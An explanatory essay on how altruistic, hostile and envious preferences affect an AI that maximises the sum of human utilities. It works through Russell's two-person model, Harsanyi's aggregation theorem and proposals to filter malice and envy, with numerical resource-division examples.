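# Altruism, Envy and the Effects of One Person's Preferences on Others in AI Decision-Making

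## The problem with two people and one machine

An other-regarding preference is a preference about how someone else's life goes. Suppose a digital assistant manages a family's calendar and has to give one free Saturday to either the father's fishing trip or his daughter's swimming gala. If the assistant books the gala, the daughter is pleased. Her father likes fishing, but he is pleased too because he likes to see her happy. Her brother, who has had no outing for a month, feels a little worse, though his own weekend hasn't changed.

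Economists have studied preferences of this kind in laboratory games since the 1980s. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A player who cared only about money would keep all of it. On average, players give away about 20 percent, and more than 60 percent give something. Welfare economists and moral philosophers have argued for much longer about how much such preferences should count when someone, such as a government, decides on behalf of many people. AI researchers now face the same question, because some of them want to build machines whose whole purpose is to satisfy human preferences, and many of those preferences are about other people.

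### A machine that learns what people want

The best-known proposal comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). He suggests three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

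Russell uses the word "preference" very broadly. Imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, and then saying which life you would rather have. Anything that could change your choice is part of your preferences, including what happens to your children, your neighbours and people you will never meet.

Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem does not require selfishness. As Russell points out, a person can rationally want only to reduce the suffering of others, and that person's utility is high when other people suffer little.

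Researchers call the formal version of Russell's proposal an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which a human and a robot take turns and both work towards the human's goal, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each goal the human might have, updates those probabilities after each human action, and uses them to decide what to do.

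The robot has to learn much more than any single request states. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gave the example of a person who asks someone to fetch coffee but would rather go without it than have anyone killed or their own bank account emptied to get it. Concern for other people is part of even an ordinary request, and a machine that missed it would get the errand wrong.

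Such concern shows in behaviour when people give something up for others. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) describes an online game in which two chefs work in separate kitchens, each trying to deliver as many soups as possible. A player can leave onions for the other on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making their own soups. The researchers trained an AI on how people played. Suppose a player gives up one soup so that the other chef can deliver three, and that soups measure how well each player is doing. A machine could take her choice as evidence that she values each of the other player's soups at least a third as much as one of her own.

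A machine that serves several people needs a way to combine what it has learned about each of them, and the simplest is to add up their utilities. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which several people first act for themselves, choosing among options with different payoffs for each person. A robot that has watched them then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. In a reply that Nathan Gardels printed in the *Noema* essay *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell defends the same rule for all of humanity. He argues that a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities would respect the plurality of human values, because each person's utility reflects that person's own values, whatever they are.

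### Russell's two-person model

*Human Compatible* contains a small model of what happens to this sum when people care about each other. Russell imagines a world with two people, Alice and Bob, and a robot that tries to help both. He divides what each person wants into two parts. The first is their own intrinsic well-being, which includes shelter, warmth, food, safety and whatever else makes their life go well apart from how others fare. The second is concern for the other person's intrinsic well-being. He acknowledges considerable dispute over whether the two separate so neatly, but sets it aside.

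Write $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the own well-being of Alice and Bob, and $U_A$ and $U_B$ for their utilities. Then

$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B$$

$$U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\,w_A$$

$C_{AB}$ is Alice's caring factor, the weight she puts on Bob's well-being relative to her own. If it is 0.5, she will give up one unit of her own well-being whenever Bob gains more than two. If it is zero, she is indifferent to him, and Russell calls her selfish. If it is negative, she wants Bob to be worse off for its own sake, which is a hostile preference. $C_{BA}$ is the weight Bob puts on Alice's well-being relative to his own.

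The robot maximises $U_A + U_B$. Putting the two equations together and collecting terms gives

$$U_A + U_B = (1 + C_{BA})\,w_A + (1 + C_{AB})\,w_B$$

Each person's weight in the machine's calculation grows with how much the *other* person cares about them. Alice's well-being gets a weight of one, plus an extra amount because Bob cares about her. Her own kindness toward Bob increases his weight, not hers.

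Russell's equations appeared in different notation in Francis Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth observed that between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian there could be any number of people for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". In a footnote about two bargainers, he supposed that one of them, whose own utility is $P$, aims at $P + \lambda\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the other's utility and $\lambda$ is a coefficient of sympathy. The other bargainer aims at $\Pi + \mu P$.

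*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a utility from social psychology, $\alpha r_{self} + \beta r_{other}$, as part of a method for getting artificial agents to cooperate. The utility is a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and the reward of others. The designers decide how much their agents care about others, whereas Russell's robot has to find out how much people care about each other.

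A linear model is only the simplest choice. In a note, Russell mentions more general models in which some people dislike severe inequality even when reducing it lowers total well-being. He also adds envy to the same linear equations, using two extra coefficients.

### Dividing a hundred units

In an example that shows how strong the effect is, the robot has 100 units of a resource to divide between Alice and Bob. Each person's own well-being is the square root of their share, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. Alice is selfish ($C_{AB} = 0$) and Bob has a caring factor of 0.5.

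The machine's objective is then $1.5\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, where $a$ is Alice's share, $b$ is Bob's and the two add up to 100. The objective is largest when giving one more unit to either person would increase it by the same amount, which happens when $\sqrt{a} = 1.5\sqrt{b}$, or $a = 2.25\,b$. Alice gets about 69 units and Bob about 31. Without Bob's kindness, each would get 50.

| Shares (Alice / Bob) | Alice's utility | Bob's own well-being | Bob's utility | Sum of utilities |
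|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 (Alice's favourite) | 10.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 69 / 31 (the machine's choice) | 8.3 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 18.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 17.7 |
| 20 / 80 (Bob's favourite) | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 15.7 |

Alice is selfish, so her utility equals her own well-being. Under the machine's choice, Bob's own well-being is much lower than hers (5.5 against 8.3), but his utility is higher (9.7 against 8.3) because half of her well-being counts towards it. This matches Russell's prediction that the nicer person will typically end up with less well-being but may still be the happier of the two.

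Bob is about as generous as the average giver in the dictator game. If he divided the 100 units himself, he would keep 80 and give Alice 20, but the machine gives her 69. If his caring factor were 1, meaning he valued Alice's well-being exactly as much as his own, he would choose an equal split, but the machine would leave him with 20.

In Edgeworth's model of bargaining, two selfish people could settle on any division of the 100 units, since every change hurts one of them. If Bob has a caring factor of 0.5, divisions that leave him more than 80 are no longer possible settlements, because both people prefer 20/80 to any of those. If Alice has the same factor, the range shrinks to the divisions between 80/20 and 20/80. At a factor of 1 each, only 50/50 remains. Edgeworth described this narrowing and called its end the utilitarian point. This point maximizes $P + \Pi$, the sum of the two utilities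 before sympathy is included, and in this example it stays at 50/50 however kind or selfish the two people are. Russell's machine instead adds the utilities after including sympathy. Most of the disagreement over other-regarding preferences is about which of these sums is the right one.

### Would Bob object?

Bob gets less than Alice only because he is nicer than she is, and Russell expects readers to find this unfair. He replies that modeling resentment would require a different model with a term for it. In the simple model, Bob is at peace with the outcome. Russell writes that Bob "would resist any attempt to transfer resources from Alice to himself", because the transfer would lower his overall happiness.

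This is false in the example. If one unit moves from Alice to Bob, Bob's own well-being rises by about 0.09 and Alice's falls by about 0.06. Bob counts her loss at half weight, or about 0.03, so he gains about 0.06 overall and should welcome the transfer.

This result doesn't depend on the square roots. When the machine has maximised the sum and both people have something, a very small transfer leaves the sum unchanged, so whatever one person loses the other gains. If Alice is selfish, she loses from a small transfer to Bob, so Bob must gain from it.

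The remark can hold in other cases. Bob resists a small transfer when the good it does him is less than $C_{BA}$ times the harm it does Alice. Combine that with the condition for a maximum at which both have something, and (leaving hostility aside) it reduces to

$$C_{AB} \times C_{BA} > 1$$

At least one of Alice and Bob must care more about the other than about themselves. Alice then wants to give Bob the last unit and Bob wants to refuse it, like friends fighting over a restaurant bill.

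If Alice is selfish, the product is zero, and the only remaining possibility is that the machine has given her everything and Bob cares about her enough to want that. When both people turn resources into well-being in the same way, this requires a caring factor above 1. If each unit does as much good as the last, so that well-being equals the share, the machine gives all 100 units to Alice as long as Bob cares about her at all. For every unit he got back, Bob would gain half a unit of utility if his factor were 0.5, but lose a whole unit if it were 2. Russell asks readers who find his remark unrealistic to think of Alice as Bob's newborn daughter, and a factor of 2 is easy to believe in that case. The example depends on that relationship and does not carry over to a colleague or a neighbour.

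This weakens Russell's reply to the charge of unfairness, because Bob can object without resentment. Even with his affection for Alice fully counted, an equal split is worth 10.6 to him and the machine's choice is worth 9.7.

He also has a reason to hide that affection. If Bob acts as though he were selfish and the machine believes him, it divides the units equally and he is better off. If he convinces it that he is hostile, with a factor of −0.5, he gets his favourite split of 20/80. Fickinger and colleagues worry about this sort of strategic behaviour in general. People who want to mislead a robot have to choose worse options for themselves while it watches, and the researchers explore how far this deters them. To feign indifference, Bob would have to withhold gifts he would like to make. Whether that is enough to keep him honest depends on how much the machine has to give out later.

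### What the model leaves open

Adding two utilities makes sense only if a unit of Alice's and a unit of Bob's measure the same thing. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that nobody could ever find this out, and Kenneth Arrow later held that such comparisons have no meaning. Russell is more hopeful. He suspects that people's scales differ, though typically not by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad guesses and improve them by observation. Even a modest factor matters a good deal in the example. If Bob's utility should count double, the weights on the two people's well-being become 2 and 2 and the machine divides equally, so an error of that size about Bob's scale would cancel the whole effect of his kindness.

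Bob's concern could also take more than one form. Suppose Alice wants to climb a dangerous mountain. Pure altruism is concern that follows the other person's own view of what is good for them, so a purely altruistic Bob weighs the climb against the danger as Alice does. Paternalistic altruism is concern for one part of another's life, such as their safety, whatever they would choose themselves. A paternalistic Bob wants her to stay at home. Russell's equations describe pure altruism as long as $w_A$ reflects Alice's own weighing of adventure against risk. For the paternalistic Bob they would need a separate term for her safety. (Bob might also care about Alice's whole utility, including the part that depends on him, and then each utility depends on the other.)

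Some economists doubt that Bob cares about Alice at all in such cases. They think givers want the "warm glow" of giving. Russell gives people the benefit of the doubt but notes that robots should keep this possibility in mind. It would affect the sum, because a man who enjoys giving may get nothing from a machine giving on his behalf.

A designer could avoid these problems by giving the machine an objective other than satisfying preferences. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot whose objective is people's power to attain their goals, measured in bits. The paper hypothesizes, without formal analysis, that this robot would generally split resources equally between two people, unless power rose so steeply with resources that concentrating them served the objective better. Bob would not lose 19 units because of his fondness for Alice, but the robot would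 also give that fondness no weight, and many people would want their fondness for others to count.

The open problems Russell lists in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, include how a machine should handle the preferences of evil people and preferences for being better off than others.

There are four main views on what the machine should do. The first is that it should count every preference at full strength, kind or hostile, which gives Alice her 69 units. The second is that it should count kind preferences and ignore hostile ones, which leads to the same division here because Alice is selfish but wishes Bob no harm. The third is that it should count only what people want for their own lives, so it adds up $w_A$ and $w_B$ and gives each person 50 units. The fourth is that it should serve one person, its user, within its duties to bystanders, the other people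 its actions affect. The right division then depends on which of the two it is working for and what it owes the other.

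## The view that every preference counts, kind or hostile

A machine that counts every preference includes both Alice's wish to see Bob fail and her wish for a warm house in its total. Few people like this idea when they first hear it. Its defenders argue that a machine leaving out some preferences will sometimes do what nobody wants, and that somebody would have to decide which ones to leave out.

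### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the mathematics in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences and society's ranking both meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, under which the value of a gamble is its expected utility. The Pareto principle links the two. It holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, that outcome is better for the group, and if everyone is indifferent between them, they are equally good. The principle covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. From these assumptions, Harsanyi proved that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

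Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example of dividing fruit between two people, but an example about evenings out works just as well. Suppose a machine can send Alice to a concert, send Bob to a football match, do both, or leave both at home. The concert is worth 6 to Alice, the match is worth 4 to Bob, and staying at home is worth zero to each. For now, neither cares how the other spends the evening.

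A coin toss could decide who goes out in two ways. In the first, Alice and Bob both go out on heads and both stay at home on tails. In the second, only Alice goes out on heads and only Bob on tails. Either way, Alice has a 50% chance of an outing worth 6 to her, so her expected utility is 3, and Bob's is 2. Since both are indifferent between the tosses, society must be too. Society also values gambles at their expected utility, so half the social value of both going out must equal half the value of Alice going alone plus half the value of Bob going alone. The social value of both going out is therefore the sum of the social values of each going out alone.

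It remains to show how the value of Alice's outing depends on her utility. A one-in-three chance of the concert is worth 2 to her and nothing to Bob, and society values that chance at a third of the concert. By the Pareto principle, any other outcome worth 2 to Alice and nothing to Bob has the same social value. Social value therefore rises in proportion to Alice's utility, and by the same reasoning in proportion to Bob's:

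$$W = k_A U_A + k_B U_B$$

The weights $k_A$ and $k_B$ are positive if society favours any change that one person prefers and the other doesn't mind. The theorem does not determine how large they are.

The proof uses only the numbers 6 and 4, not the reasons behind them. If Alice dislikes Bob and values an evening partly for his disappointment, her numbers change but the formula stays the same. Her dislike does make one step harder, because the proof needs an outcome that pleases Bob and leaves Alice's utility at zero. If his pleasure upsets her, the outcome has to make up for that in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that mathematicians can prove Harsanyi's original version without assuming that such combinations exist, though the weights are then no longer unique.

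*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a powerful AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The theorem applies if the AI's choices are consistent and there is something everyone agrees on. An AI that then maximises anything other than a weighted sum of people's preferences will, in some possible situation, choose what everyone opposes. A programmer could add a rule that the AI gives way whenever everyone agrees, but then its choices would no longer be consistent. The post is mainly about people who want to add a term for equality, but the same argument applies to a filter on hostile preferences.

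Such a filter could go wrong even in a harmless case. Suppose two chess rivals each enjoy seeing the other lose. The effort of a match takes one unit of welfare from each, the loser loses another two, and the winner gains five from the other's defeat. If they are equally good, each expects to gain half a unit, so both want to play. A machine that ignores pleasure in another person's defeat would count only an expected loss of two units each and cancel the match.

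Harsanyi's second argument starts from an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming Alice or Bob and will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A rational observer maximises the average of $U_A$ and $U_B$, which is equivalent to maximising their sum. Because the observer might become Alice and share her spite, they would want the machine to count it.

Both arguments depend on what goes into the utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome in stating the theorem in terms of what is *good for* each person, whereas Harsanyi stated it in terms of what each person prefers. If Bob's failure does Alice no good, the same proof gives a weighted sum of $w_A$ and $w_B$, which leaves out her malice. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that economists generally define utility as the satisfaction of a person's preferences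 over states of the world, and normally expect any reasonable notion of social welfare to respect the Pareto principle. Anyone who starts from that definition has already included hostile preferences. The theorem makes them hard to remove later, but it provides no independent reason to adopt the definition.

### Pleasure in another's pain

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave a different kind of reason. He imagined a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in torment, and is delighted by the thought. Smart judged this universe better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and grieves over it, because nobody is tormented in either and the sadist is happy. He thought people recoil from the sadist because real sadists do harm. In his view, the sadist's pleasure is good in itself, though it is right to condemn such pleasure for its effects.

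Critics can reply, as G. E. Moore believed and Smart denied, that the sadist's delight is bad even if it harms nobody. There is little reason to favor either philosopher's intuition over the other's.

Even if Smart is right, his example supports less than Russell's model requires. The deluded sadist has his pleasure, but he doesn't have what he wants, because nobody is suffering. In Russell's equations, by contrast, Bob's misfortune raises $U_A$ whether or not Alice hears of it. A machine built on Smart's view would count only Alice's enjoyment, which it could provide by lying to her about how Bob was doing.

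### Who would write the filter?

In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, the legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2003) hold that officials should assess social policies entirely by their effects on individuals' well-being, giving no independent weight to fairness, apart from many principles about distribution. Their earlier paper, *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, argues that anyone who gives weight to a notion of fairness that isn't solely about the distribution of income must sometimes favour a legal rule that makes everyone worse off. "Well-being" here covers whatever a person values, so it corresponds to $U$, not $w$. An official who refuses to count a taste because it is objectionable will likewise sometimes overrule everyone, as with the chess match.

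Another practical worry is who decides which preferences to exclude. Most people would agree to ignore a wish that a neighbour's child fall ill, but they would disagree about a woman who wants the man who attacked her to suffer in prison, or a worker who wants a brutal employer ruined. Whether such a wish is malice or a view about justice is a moral question, and a company that trained its own answer into an AI would settle it for everyone the AI serves. Harsanyi wanted social judgements to rest on individuals' judgements alone, without "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". A list of forbidden preferences looks a lot like a set of impersonal cultural values.

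### What malice earns

The square-root example, with its 100 units to divide, shows what this view costs. This time Bob is indifferent to Alice and only her caring factor varies. The machine maximises $\sqrt{a} + (1 + C_{AB})\sqrt{b}$, which gives these divisions:

| Alice's caring factor | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 69 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| −0.1 | 55 | 45 |
| −0.5 | 80 | 20 |
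| −0.75 | 94 | 6 |
| −1 or below | 100 | 0 |

Alice benefits from her malice toward Bob. With a caring factor of −0.5, her own well-being is 8.9, compared with 7.1 if she were indifferent to him, while Bob's falls from 7.1 to 4.5. If Bob were fond of her anyway, with a factor of 0.5, she would get 90 units. If her factor were −1, her pleasure in his misfortune would fully cancel his own interest in avoiding it, and he would get nothing.

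Now suppose both have a factor of −1.5. Each unit of well-being that one person gains adds one to the total for that person and subtracts one and a half for the other, so the total falls whenever either of them gains. The machine maximises the sum by leaving both with nothing and wasting the 100 units. If it has to hand everything out, it gives all of it to one of them, and the sum is the same whichever person it picks.

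A defender can answer that Alice and Bob prefer the machine's choice. At an equal split, each has 7.1 units of own well-being but a utility of −3.5, while if neither gets anything, each has a utility of zero. Both would rather get nothing than have any division between 31/69 and 69/31. Anyone who applies the Pareto principle to full preferences therefore has to prefer the waste to an equal split, whatever formula they use, so the trouble doesn't come from adding utilities.

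People who find this absurd have reason to doubt that the principle holds when preferences are hostile. The principle is attractive because it seems pointless to deny people something they all want, but here each person wants it only because it hurts the other.

### The defenders' replies

One reply is that the victim's loss also counts. With a factor of −0.5, Alice gains half a unit of utility for every unit of well-being Bob loses, but Bob loses a full unit, so the machine would never hurt him just to please her. Her hostility reduces the weight the machine gives his well-being when the two compete for something, but it becomes a reason to harm him only if the factor is below −1. In the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one reader proposed that an AI should leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. Another objected that such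 an AI could not free a slave whose kidnapper got much of his utility from keeping her. A machine that adds utilities would free her unless the kidnapper's loss was greater than her gain.

Defenders also say that real hostility is mostly weak. At a factor of −0.1, Alice gets only five more units than she would if she were indifferent. Most people's hostility toward most others may well be weak, but the evidence that people care about each other doesn't establish this. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude that a large majority of people have some sort of social preferences, which can include a willingness to pay to hurt someone as well as to help them.

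Incentives are a further problem, since a machine that rewards malice gives people a reason to cultivate it, or at least to fake it. Smart's approach can address this because incentives are effects too. If rewarding spite breeds more spite, and spite makes people worse off overall, then a machine that considers the long run should announce that it won't reward spite and keep to that. In ordinary cases it would then behave much like a machine that filters out hostile preferences. But it would do so only because it predicts that rewarding spite will encourage more of it. Where that prediction doesn't hold, as with a dying man whose spite nobody would copy, the machine would count the spite like any other preference.

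Harsanyi's formula also leaves room for a milder remedy, because the weights are open. If the machine counts Alice's utility at two-thirds and Bob's in full, her factor of −0.5 no longer helps her:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(w_A - 0.5\,w_B) + w_B = \tfrac{2}{3}w_A + \tfrac{2}{3}w_B$$

The machine divides the 100 units equally and still respects the Pareto principle. But the lower weight would also apply to Alice's preferences in every other decision. Her dinner would count two-thirds as much as a stranger's, even when the decision didn't involve Bob. Whoever chose the weight would also have judged her feelings, which the objection to filters was meant to prevent. And when both factors are −1.5, no pair of positive weights makes the machine share the resource.

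### When everyone has a view about everyone else

Half of the utilities in the sum belong to the person whose life is in question when there are two people, but in a large society that person is one among millions. Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, prove that a social ranking that respects the Pareto principle must closely mirror people's ethical views. In their model, each person's utility is the sum of a part for their own consumption and a part for how consumption is spread across society. According to Mori's summary of the result in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), the social ranking depends almost entirely on the parts about other people and very little on what people want for themselves.

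The result covers every ranking that rises with each person's utility, but it is easiest to understand when the ranking is a simple sum of utilities. Suppose there are eight billion people and each has a caring factor of one billionth towards every other person. Nobody would notice feelings that faint, but together they add about 8 to the weight on each person's well-being, compared with 1 from that person's own interest in it.

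Counting every preference does little harm if everyone is purely altruistic, since strangers then want for each person what that person wants anyway. It can do more harm if their altruism is paternalistic. Suppose that riding a motorcycle is worth 100 units to one woman, and that each of a million other people would be a thousandth of a unit happier if she stopped. Their mild disapproval adds up to 1,000 units, so the machine takes away her motorcycle. Eden and Piacquadio conclude more generally that if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, a social ranking that respects the Pareto principle must be paternalistic too. Similarly, they find that people's dislike of unequal incomes among strangers tightly limits how averse to inequality the social ranking can be.

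Some defenders may welcome this, since they wanted a machine that reflects people's values and not its maker's, and the theorem suggests that they would get one. But a person has almost no say over her own life if enough others have an opinion about it. Mori starts from the opposite assumption, that society should defer to each person when only that person's life is at stake, and gives up the Pareto principle to keep it. Amartya Sen had shown in 1970 that even a very limited right to decide one's own affairs can conflict with that principle. Another common complaint is that a sum like this counts some people's well-being more than once.

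The reply that hostility is weak also fails when many people are hostile. Suppose that 10,000 people in Bob's town each have a caring factor of −0.0002 towards him. None of them would give up one unit of their own well-being unless he lost more than 5,000 as a result. But their factors add up to −2, which lowers the weight on his well-being from 1 to −1, so the machine has a reason to make him miserable even if nobody gains anything else from it. His loss still counts in full, but the crowd's satisfaction is twice as large. Four relatives who each cared about him at 0.5 would bring his weight back up to 1, while the weight of a man with no family or friends would stay at −1. Harsanyi himself later decided that hostile preferences should be left out of the sum.

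## The view that kindness counts and hostility does not

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argued that people's moral commitments to one another rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards Alice gives others a reason to help her get what she wants, but no amount of it can oblige them to help her hurt Bob out of malice. He concluded that society should ignore "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" when it adds up what people want. As Chang notes, Harsanyi still counted people's concern for their family and friends.

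### Cleaning up what people want

Harsanyi would correct people's preferences in two steps. The first replaces the preferences a person shows in behaviour with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This should remove some apparent hostility. Russell imagines an angry, frustrated woman who slaps a stubborn ten-year-old and may regret it at once. A robot watching her should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not to a wish to see the child suffer.

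Even after calm reflection, some people would still want others to suffer, and Harsanyi excludes those wishes too. This is harder for him to justify, because he also believed that what is good for a person depends only on that person's own wants. He answers that a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Society gives Alice's wish for dinner the same weight as anyone else's and ignores only her wish that Bob go hungry.

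The argument from goodwill gives a reason not to help people do harm, so it doesn't cover every hostile pleasure. Smart's deluded sadist hurts nobody, and goodwill towards him seems to favour letting him enjoy himself. Harsanyi cites Smart as holding the contrary view but doesn't answer him. This gap in the argument matters little when a machine divides money or jobs, because whatever it gives Alice to satisfy her malice comes out of Bob's share.

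*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) argues more generally for "laundering", or cleaning up, dirty preferences. A theory that aims only to give people what they want cannot distinguish the utility of feeding a starving person from that of indulging the person's sadism. Philosophers often respond by giving the possible victims rights. Goodin thinks they should first try to launder the preferences, and that they hesitate only because they know too little about what preferences consist of. Economists usually treat a preference as just a ranking of outcomes and don't ask what lies behind it.

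Chang retells an example of Sen's that shows how much a ranking leaves out. A government could tax a rich person to help a poor one, or it could let the poor one torture the rich one for pleasure. Each person's utility might be the same under both policies, so an official who looked only at utilities would have no reason to prefer the tax.

American courts already ignore some hostile preferences. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child for marrying a man of another race. Private prejudices might be beyond the reach of the law, the Court said, but the law could not "directly or indirectly, give them effect".

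### The rule as a formula

In Russell's model, the rule amounts to setting every negative caring factor to zero. The machine then maximises

$$\bigl(1 + \max(C_{BA}, 0)\bigr)\,w_A + \bigl(1 + \max(C_{AB}, 0)\bigr)\,w_B$$

Each person's weight is one plus whatever kindness others feel for them, so it cannot fall below one. The machine therefore never has a reason to make Bob miserable as an end in itself, even if 10,000 people in his town would enjoy it.

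With a caring factor of −0.5, Alice got 80 of the 100 units when the machine counted her malice. When it ignores her malice, she gets 50. If Bob is fond of her, with a factor of 0.5, she gets 69 instead of 90. She would get the same 50 or 69 if she were indifferent to him, so her malice now neither raises nor lowers her share. Any affection for him would still reduce her share, so she still has a reason to hide it.

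Chang explains why it isn't enough for a designer to discount hostility heavily instead of ignoring it. The philosopher R. M. Hare had conceded that a utilitarian would have to satisfy a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews if it were strong enough to outweigh all their suffering, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi felt so strongly. Chang replies that many people's weaker desires could together outweigh the suffering. If a machine counted hostility at a tenth of its strength, ten times as many hostile people would cancel the discount.

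Filtering sometimes leads to a decision that goes against everyone's preferences, as when the machine cancelled a match that both chess rivals wanted to play. Chang's solution is to give unanimous preferences priority and to use principles of fairness only when people disagree. The rivals would get their match because neither objects, while Bob could still invoke the filter against Alice. Chang's rankings are complete and transitive, but they violate some conditions that theorists often impose and that he considers too restrictive.

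Chang's rule helps less when Alice and Bob each have a factor of −1.5. Both would rather waste the 100 units than share them equally, so the machine would have to rank the waste above the equal split. The plain filter gives them 50 each, against the wishes of both. Anyone who thinks that result is better has to give up the Pareto principle for hostile preferences but can keep it for the preferences that remain after filtering. Harsanyi's theorem then still leads to a weighted sum, but of the corrected utilities.

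Somebody also has to decide which preferences need correcting. In *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, Segal and Zhou (2026) suggest two ways for a society to do this when its members disagree about the corrections. In the first, each member corrects everyone's preferences and combines them into one view, and society then combines the members' views. In the second, society combines everyone's opinions about Alice's preferences into a single corrected version, does the same for Bob, and then combines the two. If both methods lead to the same ranking, the rule for combining preferences must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities.

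Suppose one of three people would count Alice's factor of −0.5 in full and the other two would set it to zero. If the machine takes a simple average, it uses a factor of about −0.17 and gives her 59 units. The designer would then no longer decide how much hostility counts, but a hostile majority could make its own hostility count again. The designer would also still choose whose opinions to include. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, warns that designers can rig such a process to get the results they want while appearing to defer to society.

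### Envy and pride

Russell guardedly agrees with Harsanyi. He thinks it reasonable for designers to build in a "cautious" bias against hostile preferences. But he believes that hostility is more common than people expect, and that most of it comes from envy and pride rather than sadism. The development economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, all his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

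In Russell's model, envy and pride are reactions to the gap between two people's well-being. Let $E$ be the strength of Alice's envy, $P$ the strength of her pride, and $C$ her caring factor towards Bob. Then

$$U_A = w_A + C\,w_B - E\,(w_B - w_A) + P\,(w_A - w_B)$$

The term with $E$ lowers her utility when Bob is ahead of her, and the term with $P$ raises it when she is ahead of him. Collecting everything that multiplies $w_A$ and everything that multiplies $w_B$ gives

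$$U_A = (1 + E + P)\,w_A + (C - E - P)\,w_B$$

Envy and pride therefore lower the coefficient on Bob's well-being, just as malice does. If Alice has a caring factor of 0.2, envy of 0.3 and pride of 0.1, the coefficient is −0.2. She would be happier if Bob did worse, even if she gained nothing else, because his loss would narrow a gap that hurts her or widen one she enjoys.

Russell calls this formula somewhat oversimplified. Both terms apply whoever is ahead, so only the total of $E$ and $P$ matters. In a more realistic version, envy would hurt only the person who is behind.

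Unlike malice, envy also raises the coefficient on Alice's *own* well-being, because any improvement in her life gives her the added pleasure of a better position relative to Bob. Suppose Alice's only feeling about Bob is envy of 0.5, and Bob is indifferent to her. A machine that counts everything maximises $1.5\sqrt{a} + 0.5\sqrt{b}$ and gives her 90 units, ten more than she got with malice of the same size.

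As a result, a filter that only sets negative coefficients on Bob's well-being to zero doesn't remove the whole effect of envy. The machine must also remove the comparison itself, so that Alice's utility returns to $w_A + C\,w_B$. The table gives the division between Alice and an indifferent Bob under each approach.

| Alice's feelings about Bob | Count everything | Set negative coefficients to zero | Take out envy itself |
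|---|---|---|---|
| Malice ($C = -0.5$) | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Envy ($E = 0.5$) | 90 / 10 | 69 / 31 | 50 / 50 |
| Affection and envy ($C = 0.5$, $E = 0.5$) | 69 / 31 | 69 / 31 | 31 / 69 |

In the last row, Alice's affection and envy cancel, so her choices look like those of a selfish person. A machine that could tell the two feelings apart would give Bob more than twice as much as one that couldn't.

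Envy is less destructive than malice when both people feel it equally. Alice gains from the comparison exactly what Bob loses, so the two effects cancel in the sum however strong the envy is, and the machine divides the 100 units equally without any filter. Mutual malice of −1.5, by contrast, led it to waste everything. Russell makes a similar point about what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods, such as an Olympic medal or an impressive car, which people value partly because others don't have them. Alice can't improve her relative position without worsening Bob's.

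### When envy has a point

Suppose Bob does the same work as Alice for half the pay and resents it. Harsanyi put envy and resentment on the same list as sadism and made no exception for people with a just complaint. This seems harsh, because people who have been treated badly have more to resent than most.

Bob's resentment may include several wishes. He wants higher pay, which would improve his own life, and the machine counts that in $w_B$. If he would also welcome a cut in Alice's pay that left his own unchanged, the filter ignores only that wish. He may also think the difference in pay is unfair. If he is right, he should get a raise whether or not he is upset. A colleague who cheerfully accepted the same low pay would deserve the same raise, but a machine that measured injustice by resentment would give that colleague less.

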